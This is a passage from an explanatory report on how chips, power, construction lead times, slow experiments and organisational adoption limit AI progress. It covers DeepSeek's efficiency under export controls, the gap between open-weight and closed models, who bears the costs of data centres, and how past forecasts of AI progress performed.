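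By this estimate, the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. But the 9% is an average over a period in which the use of AI in research grew from little to a great deal, so the latest models may add more per point. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that an acceleration could be narrow, with AI improving quickly at optimising algorithms but not at work that is harder to check.

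AI systems that do research need chips to run on, even before they start any experiments. Suppose a developer's chips can supply the work of 10,000 researchers on the half of research tasks that AI can do. If a new model can do all of the tasks but needs as much computing to run, the same 10,000 must cover twice as many tasks. Tadepalli therefore argues that a software-driven explosion requires models that are both more capable and cheaper to run. In Tadepalli's main estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the twofold gain needed. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but that share depends on the chosen ranges and is not a forecast probability.

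Tadepalli's estimate leaves out compute for experiments. Including it would raise the measured growth of research inputs and lower the return on research from 1.07 to about 0.8, below the threshold. The estimate of capability may also be too favourable. It assumes that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the research work left to people, but METR measures that horizon on tasks a computer can score, while much of what people still do at Anthropic is deciding which problems are worth working on.

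The speed-up at Anthropic cannot settle the dispute either, because the industry's supply of chips was growing rapidly at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues propose that developers give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. Developers could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

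## Time: construction, experiments and adoption

Ten chip factories can make ten times as many chips as one, but each chip still takes months to make. A buyer with unlimited money can outbid others for existing chips, but cannot get a new one made within a week.

Money can shorten many waits. A developer can order equipment before it has a building permit, pay another buyer for its place in a manufacturer's queue, or hire two crews to work at the same time. These measures stop helping once the remaining steps must be done in order, as when workers have to install a cooling system before they can test it.

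### How long things take

Published lead times for the same kind of project can differ greatly because sources count from different starting points. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months for building a large data centre. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) gives more than four years in some cases for the whole project, from buying the land to handing over the site.

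The table also uses the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) for transmission lines, and *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2016), by DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, for drugs. The figure for a training run is calculated from the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, assuming that OpenAI used 300,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of full speed.

| Item | Lead time | Counted from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
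| Large training run | about three months | start of the run | calculated from Epoch AI's estimate |
| Data-centre building | 12 to 18 months | start of construction | Axios |
| Chip factory | 1.6 to 2.2 years | start of construction | GATE |
| Transformer | two to three years | order | IEA |
| Whole data-centre project | sometimes over four years | purchase of the land | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
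| Gas turbine | around five years | order | IEA |
| Transmission line | four to eight years in advanced economies | start of the project | IEA |
| New drug | about eight years | first test in people, up to approval | DiMasi and colleagues |
| Mine | well over a decade | discovery of the ore | IEA |

A developer could finish twenty such training runs, one after another, while it waited for one gas turbine.

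### The critical path of one data centre

A data centre takes less time than the sum of these lead times, because many of the waits overlap. The opening date depends on the chain of dependent steps that takes longest, which engineers call the critical path. Any other step can run late by some amount, called its slack, without delaying the opening.

Suppose a company requests a grid connection for a large site and gets it in five years, the low end of the IEA's range for places with long queues. Permits and design take 18 months. The company then orders transformers, which take 30 months to arrive, and starts construction, which takes 18 months. Installing and testing the computers takes three months once everything else is ready.

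| Step | Starts in month | Ends in month | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 0 | 60 | none |
| Permits and design | 0 | 18 | 12 months |
| Transformers | 18 | 48 | 12 months |
| Building | 18 | 36 | 24 months |
| Installation and testing | 60 | 63 | none |

The site opens after 63 months, and finishing the building a year early would not change that. If the company found on-site power that was ready by month 30, it would have power 30 months sooner but open only 12 months sooner, in month 51, because it would still have to wait for transformers. Ordering the transformers on the first day as well would bring the opening forward to month 39, and the date would then depend on when the building was finished. But the company would be paying for transformers before it knew whether it could build.

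Oracle's Project Jupiter, a planned campus in New Mexico, shows how a company can address one delay and still face another. Oracle first proposed to power the campus with gas turbines. After receiving about 7,155 comments, the state's environment department postponed its decision on the turbines and ordered a public hearing. In April 2026, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which emit far fewer nitrogen oxides. But the fuel cells also run on gas, which has to come through a new pipeline. The state had refused to let that pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Oracle later issued a force majeure notice, which a company uses to excuse delays outside its control, according to The Week's *Data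 centers* (2026).

Inexperienced developers often underestimate how long the later steps of construction take. DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site in four months by prefabricating much of the structure. The outer building went up quickly, but suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took far longer than putting up the walls. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the work took 10 to 11 months, which is still very fast for the industry.

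One late part can hold up a whole site, as Andrew Likens of the data-centre developer Crusoe points out in TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed*. If a site needs ten separate deliveries and each has a 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. So a schedule can be too optimistic even when the estimate for each part is reasonable.

Delays are also expensive. In October 2026, the Australian data centre operator NextDC cut its earnings forecast by more than a third because power infrastructure at one Melbourne campus was late, according to Telecompaper's *NextDC cuts forecast as Melbourne power delays hit data centre growth*. It also suspended new projects.

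### How much of 2026's planned capacity slipped

In July 2026, the market intelligence firm Currence estimated that 30% to 50% of the large data-centre capacity due that year would probably be late, as Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*. Currence had recently changed its name from Sightline Climate, as its founders explain in Zou and Taylor's *The IPO boom is back, baby!*. Sightline Climate (2026) had published the same figures by early March, so they do not reflect what builders did in the spring and summer.

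The firm tracked 777 announced data centres of more than 50 megawatts each, with a combined capacity of 190 gigawatts. Developers had scheduled about 16 gigawatts, in roughly 140 projects, to open in 2026. Of that, 5 gigawatts were under construction, and the other 11 showed no sign of building work. A quarter of the projects had not disclosed where their power would come from, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). In 2025, 26% of 110 scheduled projects were late.

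The 16 gigawatts were a worldwide total, and the firm had recorded only nine cancellations, but some headlines reported that half of American data centres were being "canceled or delayed". In the firm's worst case, half of the 16 gigawatts would be delayed. The remaining 8 would still set an annual record, exceeding the nearly 6 that opened in 2025.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with its own data. At least 3 of the 8 to 11 gigawatts expected to open would have to come from sites with no visible construction in February, and those sites would have to be finished faster than the usual 12 to 18 months. Either the forecast was too high or the firm had missed some construction.

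Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that it missed a lot. They calculate from satellite images that two large technology companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. They also think many of the late projects never had a realistic date. For example, one new developer announced a possible 400-megawatt campus in Texas, with the first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a customer. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for sites that big cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for rented ones.

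SemiAnalysis sells a rival database, and a forecast can be wrong even if it barely changes. The satellite evidence is more persuasive, and the two firms disagree less than their headlines suggest. A large share of announced projects can be delayed even if most of the serious ones open roughly on time, because so many announced sites lack money, equipment or a grid connection.

Nobody has published a full count of what opened in 2026, so neither firm's forecast has been properly tested. The property company CBRE put capacity in the main markets it covers at 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of the year, with only 1.4% vacant, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. That figure covers existing space and doesn't show how much new space was late. Goldman Sachs predicted in the autumn that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity would come online, according to Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom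 continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*. Anyone forecasting AI's growth from announcements should probably discount them by roughly 40% to 50%.

### Experiments that cannot be hurried

Some experiments are slow because researchers have to wait for natural processes. Suppose a trial of a heart drug needs 300 heart attacks among its participants before researchers can tell whether the drug works, and 2% of participants have one each year. The trial takes three years with 5,000 participants and one year with 15,000, so spending more to enroll more people saves two years. But if the drug damages the liver only after three years of use, a one-year trial will miss the damage however many people take part.

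In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found signs that slow steps like this are already holding up researchers who use AI. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

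Checking AI's work also takes up some of the time it saves. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of that time verifying the output. These are scientists' own estimates, and the sample may contain too many frequent AI users because Codreanu and colleagues recruited through online panels.

A longer backlog can be useful if it gives a laboratory better ideas to test. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a year and 5% of them succeed. Another 200 ideas of the same quality would add no discoveries because the laboratory couldn't test them, but if AI helped it pick better ideas and 10% succeeded, it would make twice as many discoveries with the same equipment. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not examined the quality of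 the hypotheses, so it doesn't show whether the backlog is useful or mostly mediocre.

Better candidates could greatly reduce the number of tests a laboratory needs, as protein design suggests. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that the company's models designed proteins that attach to 14 of 15 chosen targets, and that between 22% and 35% of individual designs worked. Designing such a protein is an early step towards some drugs, and used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. At a 22% success rate, a laboratory needs to test about 13 designs for a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, if the designs succeed independently. At 1%, it would need about 300. Each test still takes as long as before, and a drug based on the protein would still face years of trials in people.

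Having the right idea early can save years too. The microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* reports that the company's AI agent, Co-Scientist, ranked the same unpublished explanation first among five within two days. Penadés could recognise it as correct because his team had already done the laboratory work. A team starting from the AI's list would still have had to do that work, but it might have avoided several mistaken lines of research.

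Mathematicians and programmers should gain most from AI because they can often test ideas on a computer. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions and models how far AI could raise scientific output. With current abilities and wide adoption, output would rise 1.96-fold in computing and 1.41-fold in chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). If AI did all non-physical work, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in the most computational fields but only three- to fourfold in laboratory sciences, where physical tasks take about 40% of researchers' time.

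By Amdahl's law, that 40% would limit the gain to 2.5-fold. The model predicts a larger gain because it holds the research budget constant, so presumably the money saved on desk work pays for extra laboratory work. None of these gains has been observed. The model also undercounts the cost of equipment and materials, and this undercounting would make its laboratory figures too high.

### The precedent of factory electrification

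New technology has often taken decades to raise productivity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, is the best-known account of why. Power companies opened the first central generating stations in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

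A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Many early adopters replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel, but every machine still had to stay where a belt could reach it.

The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes usually required a new factory, and owners whose old factories still worked had little reason to pay for one. Fast-growing industries, which were building new plants anyway, changed first. David calculated that the spread of these smaller motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

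A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is much like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept its old drive shafts. Electrification is a better guide to the order of events in AI adoption than to how long they will take, since a firm can usually reorganise office work without constructing a new building.

### How widely and deeply people use AI at work

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI differ because the questions differ. McKinsey put the share at nearly nine in ten, but it counts a multinational as using AI even if its marketing department has the only AI tool. The US Census Bureau, which surveys firms of every size, including very small ones, found in August 2025 that only 9.7% had recently used AI to produce goods or services. That share has probably risen since.

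Depth matters more for productivity, and most of McKinsey's respondents did not report redesigning workflows around AI.

Scientists use AI more than most occupations do, but they still concentrate on a few tasks. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of their requests, scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the answer. In Anthropic's data, only 4.2% of scientific sessions in the Claude chatbot were about generating ideas, although the scientists Anthropic interviewed considered that the most important activity for new discoveries.

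### Whether organisations will set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Two of them took a similar position earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

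Suppose an insurance claim takes 20 days to settle, but staff work on it for only three hours. The claim spends the rest of the time waiting for documents, a manager's approval and the next payment run. An AI system that did all the staff's work instantly would save three hours. To save two weeks, the insurer would have to decide which claims can skip a manager's approval, who is responsible when the AI pays a false claim, and whether to make payments every day.

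People have taken up AI far faster than factories took up electricity. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (October 2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave 1.2 billion users across its products by September 2026. Personal agents are spreading quickly too. Meta said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

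These numbers show that access is no longer the obstacle, but they are weak evidence of adoption by organisations. Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week counts as a user. A person can also start using a chatbot in a minute without permission, whereas a hospital first has to agree on who checks the chatbot's answers.

A better objection is that AI can do some of the work of adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which could not help design the new factory, an AI agent can read an old computer system, write the software that connects to it, draft new procedures and test them on past cases. If such work takes up most of the time adoption needs, better models will make adoption faster. They will help less where the delay comes from a regulator, a union agreement or a manager who does not want to lose a department.

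Kapoor and colleagues do not think those obstacles are permanent either. They accept that clinical trials may hold up new drugs even if AI finds candidates quickly, but they think the useful question is how to test drugs faster, for instance with more computer simulation. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly institutions can change.

So far the evidence favours Kapoor and colleagues, because AI use has spread much further than the redesign of work around it. New companies could change that, as expanding industries did with electric motors. A firm that builds its work around AI from the start has nothing to redesign, and an established insurer can adapt slowly only until such a firm takes its customers. Hospitals, courts and tax offices rarely face that kind of competition, so they will probably take longest to change.

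## How scarcity changes which AI is built, where and for whom

A developer that cannot get enough chips has a strong reason to design models that need fewer of them, so a shortage can change what engineers invent as well as how fast they work.

### Inventing around a shortage

John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors put more effort into using less of it, which economists call induced innovation. A developer that spends $80 million a year on compute and $20 million on staff would save $8 million a year from an idea that cuts its compute needs by 10%. If compute doubles in price and the developer cannot easily use less, the same idea saves $16 million, while a 10% cut in staff time still saves $2 million. A legal limit on chips has a similar effect, because each chip the developer saves is worth what it could have earned with one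 more.

The best-known test of how scarcity changes AI is in China, where American export controls restrict developers' supply of chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips to comply with American rules. Its engineers explain the model's design in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

V3 is a sparse model, which means it divides most of its parameters among many small networks, called experts, and uses a few experts for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, while a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for a dense Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

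Sparsity saves computation but not memory, because the chips have to hold every expert, including those not in use. DeepSeek therefore also used less precise numbers, with 8 bits per parameter instead of 16, which halves the memory the parameters take up. In tests on smaller models, 8-bit training reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%.

The experts also sit on different machines, which are connected by slow links. V3 sends each token to eight specialised experts, which could require eight transfers between machines. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and used the faster links inside each machine for the remaining transfers.

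Later Chinese models are even sparser. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Moonshot's Kimi K2, and DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives those for V4-Pro.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 1,040 billion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
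| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 billion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

DeepSeek's V4-Pro stores most of its experts at 4 bits per parameter. To process a million tokens of text, it needs 27% as many operations per token as the earlier V3.2 and a tenth of the memory to keep track of them. DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. Using the standard estimate of six operations per token for each parameter used, pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations, roughly 1% of the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek judged that the model's reasoning was three to six months behind the best closed models at release.

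### Why the cause is hard to prove

Export controls limited DeepSeek. It designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000 because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints". The company might still have developed the same methods with more chips.

Developers with plenty of chips also build sparse models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, for example, has 128 experts and uses four per token. Efficiency was also improving long before the US export controls. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months over 12 years. It adds that DeepSeek had a cluster of 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips from before the controls, which may have helped the company find its efficient methods.

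DeepSeek's savings were also smaller than many people thought. Its figure of $5.576 million covers only V3's final training run. Allen noted in testimony to Congress that it excludes the hundreds of experiments that came before.

Scarcity can also hold back innovation by limiting experiments, though how much is uncertain. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. But Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, not failed attempts, and did not model how researchers would adapt to a shortage.

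*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure a response. It examines how often developers copied open language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the weeks around four American policy events. Copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among developers the study associated with China, and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. Chinese research on efficiency also increased after the 2022 controls.

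The difference is suggestive but small, at about one extra copy per project every seven or eight weeks. Jin and colleagues inferred location from the time of day, so their Chinese group probably includes many Europeans. DeepSeek also released V3 less than four weeks after the last of the four events, and the release could have attracted Chinese developers regardless of what the US government did.

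DeepSeek's own account is good evidence that chip limits influenced particular engineering choices, but there is much weaker evidence that those limits made Chinese AI more efficient overall.

### How far open-weight models trail

Many leading Chinese developers release their models' weights. This eases their chip shortage, because anyone who downloads a model has to supply the chips to run it. But Chinese policy promoted open development well before the export controls on chips, so scarcity is at most part of why they release them.

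*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding when a closed public model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

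| Ability measured | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General, December 2026 | about three months | Raschka |
| General, average from January to May 2026 | four months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | six to seven months | Epoch AI |

The cybersecurity estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and predates the release of Kimi's weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute had earlier found a gap of four to seven months for older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

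All of these estimates may understate the real gap. Closed developers may have stronger models that they have not released, and public benchmarks can overstate the abilities of models whose developers have prepared for them. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones.

Even so, the gap is small compared with the difference in compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A follower can spend less because it can copy methods that already work and train on a stronger model's answers. Access to chips does not explain the whole gap. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of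 AI compute.

### Where data centres go

Developers can put many AI data centres far from their users, wherever they can get power soonest, because distance adds little to the time users wait. Light takes about 50 milliseconds to travel through 5,000 kilometres of optical fibre and back, while a chatbot may need several seconds to answer. Water affects the choice of cooling more often than the choice of region.

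Data-residency rules require companies to keep certain records in a particular country. India's central bank, for example, has required payment companies to store payment data in India since 2018. Under such rules, a bank may need servers in a country even if power or land is harder to get there.

Places that attract many data centres can become harder to build in. Data centres clustered in northern Virginia because of its fibre connections, tax breaks and existing customers, and they now use about a quarter of the state's electricity, according to IEA figures cited by Tubaro (2025) in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*. In March 2025, Loudoun County, which has the largest cluster, stopped approving data centres automatically in certain zones, so developers there need a vote by the county board. In August 2025, a judge voided the rezoning of more than 2,000 acres for data centres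 in neighbouring Prince William County after residents sued, and the developers appealed.

Computing in orbit would avoid objections from neighbours and waits for grid connections. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 chip in November 2025, and Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. These are experiments, far smaller than a data centre. A gigawatt of computing in orbit would need roughly 2.5 square kilometres of solar panels. It would also need about 1.2 square kilometres of radiators at room temperature, because heat can leave only as radiation in a vacuum.

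### Who gets scarce compute

A company that is short of compute has reason to serve the customers who pay most for each hour of chip time. If a business customer brings in $5 an hour, a subscriber $2 and a free user nothing, the free user would be served last. Anthropic's limits on subscribers at busy times fit this pattern, but companies rarely publish their priorities. They may also protect free users to attract future customers. Long contracts also reserve chips for buyers who can promise money years ahead.

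Universities usually cannot afford large amounts of computing power. The $30 million that Congress approved for the National AI Research Resource would rent about 920 processors for a year at $3.72 per processor-hour, the price at which a new one-gigawatt site would pay for itself. Barnett extrapolates that by 2028 developing a typical new training method will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Because newer processors are faster than H100s, the national programme could support a few such projects at once, but no more. University researchers are therefore likely to focus on smaller models and on testing models that companies have built.

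Poorer countries face much the same price for computing power but have less money to pay it. Renting eight processors for a month would cost nearly $22,000, roughly eight times India's yearly output per person. Governments can also withhold models directly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required Anthropic to get an American licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Even a short-lived order of this kind gives other countries a reason to want models they can run themselves.

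Small and open models can partly ease the effects of scarcity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models able to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a model that runs offline on East African farmers' phones and diagnoses disease in cassava leaves, and speech models that a New Zealand broadcaster is building for the Māori language. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has reason to pick encouraging cases, but they show people building AI for groups that large companies have little commercial reason to serve.

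*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this approach the default for public services. It is a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, not government policy. An organisation would first define the task, then ask whether the task needs AI, and then choose the smallest model that does the job with a tested safety margin. Public bodies would share computing and software instead of each building their own, and would design services for Indian languages from the start. The paper also proposes a cap on total resource use, because growing demand can cancel out efficiency gains.

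Frugal AI suits services whose results a public body can specify in advance, such as reading a standard form. It suits an open-ended research agent less well, because nobody knows beforehand how capable the model must be. The framework also needs trials that compare the cost and quality of its models with those of larger ones.

### Who bears the costs

Residents near a data centre may face polluted air, as in Memphis, or higher water rates, as in Newton County, Georgia. They often get some tax revenue in return, but most of the people who use the AI live elsewhere.

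Other burdens fall on people further away. Tubaro traces raw materials from Argentina to the United States and from Madagascar to Japan and South Korea, and data work from Madagascar to France. Data workers record speech, label examples and check models' answers. Sometimes they secretly do a task that customers believe AI is doing. Most work through platforms that treat them as independent contractors, without job security or social protection.

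Tubaro cites a market estimate that spending on data work was $3.77 billion in 2024 and will reach $17.1 billion in 2030. Even the 2030 figure is about 2% of what five American companies expect to invest in 2026. AI companies could therefore afford to pay data workers considerably more, but competition between suppliers keeps pay down.

Tubaro argues that these arrangements stop poorer countries from moving into better-paid parts of the industry. The article is mainly conceptual and does not measure what miners and data workers would earn otherwise. A job with bad conditions can still pay better than the local alternatives. The people affected differ greatly in their power to object. An American county can refuse a permit, while a data worker who refuses a task can usually be replaced by someone in another country.

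Opposition to data centres became a political force in the United States in 2026. In April, Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large new data centres, but the governor vetoed it. Microsoft promised in January to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and in March several large technology companies signed a similar pledge at the White House. Such promises protect households from higher bills only if regulators write them into the rates that data centres pay.

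Opposition has delayed or changed projects more clearly than it has reduced the total. Oracle, for example, switched to fuel cells in New Mexico after thousands of public comments. Sightline Climate had recorded only nine cancellations by early 2026, though that was before most of the year's disputes. Developers may also respond by moving to places where residents are less organised, which would not reduce the overall burden.

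### Two views of concentration

Five companies own most of the world's AI compute. One view is that this concentration makes good use of scarce resources. If a model costs $1 billion to train, ten companies each training their own would spend $10 billion, while one company serving all their customers would spend $1 billion. A large company can also keep its chips busier by serving customers in different time zones. RAND argues that access to more chips lets American companies run far more experiments than their competitors, which speeds up progress.

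The other view is that whoever controls a scarce input gains power over everyone who needs it. Anthropic depends on a competitor, xAI, for some of its computing, and a cloud company can decide which startups get chips during a shortage. Ravindran and colleagues cite research warning that the race to build larger models concentrates decision-making and distorts research priorities. The single company in the example above would save $9 billion, but it would not have to share the saving with customers.

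Open-weight models limit that power to some extent. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on one index and cost 60% as much, so a closed developer that raised its prices sharply would risk losing customers. But customers who switched would still need chips, often rented from the same few companies. Open weights therefore reduce the power of model developers more than that of chip owners.

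Control of chips may not last. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that export controls have seldom stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. Shared public computing of the kind Ravindran and colleagues propose could keep some economies of scale without giving one company control, but the government running it would decide who gets access.

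## Testing the framework against forecasts, scenarios and objections

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* is a good test of whether we can predict AI's course from resources, because it gave numbers and enough time has passed to check some of them. The compute used for the largest training runs had reached roughly 5 × 10²⁵ operations and was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would bring it to about 2 × 10²⁹ in 2030. Epoch AI asked whether power, chips, data or latency (unavoidable delays within a training run) would stop this growth, and concluded that a run of that size would probably be possible.

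### Four limits on training in 2030

Epoch AI converted each resource into the largest training run it would allow. For power, it started with Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 H100s that needed about 27 megawatts. A 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise numbers to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times that of Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts (GW). The run would also need almost 20 million H100-equivalents.

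Developers usually enlarge a model in proportion to its training data, so the compute they can use grows with the square of the data. With 30 times as much text, they can train a model with 30 times as many parameters, which takes 900 times the compute.

Latency matters because training has to finish one batch of data before it starts the next. Suppose data centres spread across the United States take 110 milliseconds to exchange results after each batch. A 300-day training run would still have time for about 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens each, that comes to 14 quadrillion tokens, hundreds of times the largest known training sets.

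| Limit | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (operations) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | largest site doubling every ten months |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | growing faster than expected |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | the main shortage |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | no clear sign of a shortage |
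| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | untested |

So far, training compute has closely followed the trend. Two years of fourfold annual growth from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives 8 × 10²⁶, and GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶. Extending the earlier trend would have given the same forecast without any study of resources, but the study added a reason to trust that forecast.

Epoch AI was less successful at predicting which resource would run short first. It expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chips, but by 2026 companies were shorter of chips than of power. It had deliberately used cautious forecasts from electricity companies, which implied that American AI data centres would have about 30 GW available in 2030. AI data centres worldwide already had about 30 GW at the end of 2025. The United States had nearly 22 GW of that if its share of the power matched its share of AI compute,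 about 72%.

The chip forecast was more accurate. Epoch AI expected production to grow 30% to 100% a year and chips to become 44% faster each year, so the computing power sold would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year. But Epoch AI expected packaging and memory to remain the bottleneck, and by 2026 the bottleneck was advanced wafers. It had mentioned that AI chips might take over TSMC's best production lines, but left this out of its main forecast.

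The study also assumed that one company could put about 26% of all AI computing capacity into a single run. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's whole fleet made up 11% to 15% of that capacity. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, training compute would now have to grow about 3.5-fold a year. That is faster than the world's stock of chips has been growing, so developers would have to devote a larger share of chips to the biggest runs or train for longer.

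### What forecasters missed

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
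|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

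In March 2025, Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing when models answer, and better software around agents. All four have kept working so far. Todd's largest errors were about test scores, so the problem was in predicting what results these inputs would produce.

One mistake was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step. On the curve that scores tend to follow, it is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The other was to expect a recent acceleration to fade. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates that acceleration to April 2024, when the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster. The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. That year, growth in sales of AI computing slowed from about sixfold to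 about 2.5-fold. Someone who watched only chip sales might have expected AI to slow down, but chips from the 2023 rush were still coming into use.

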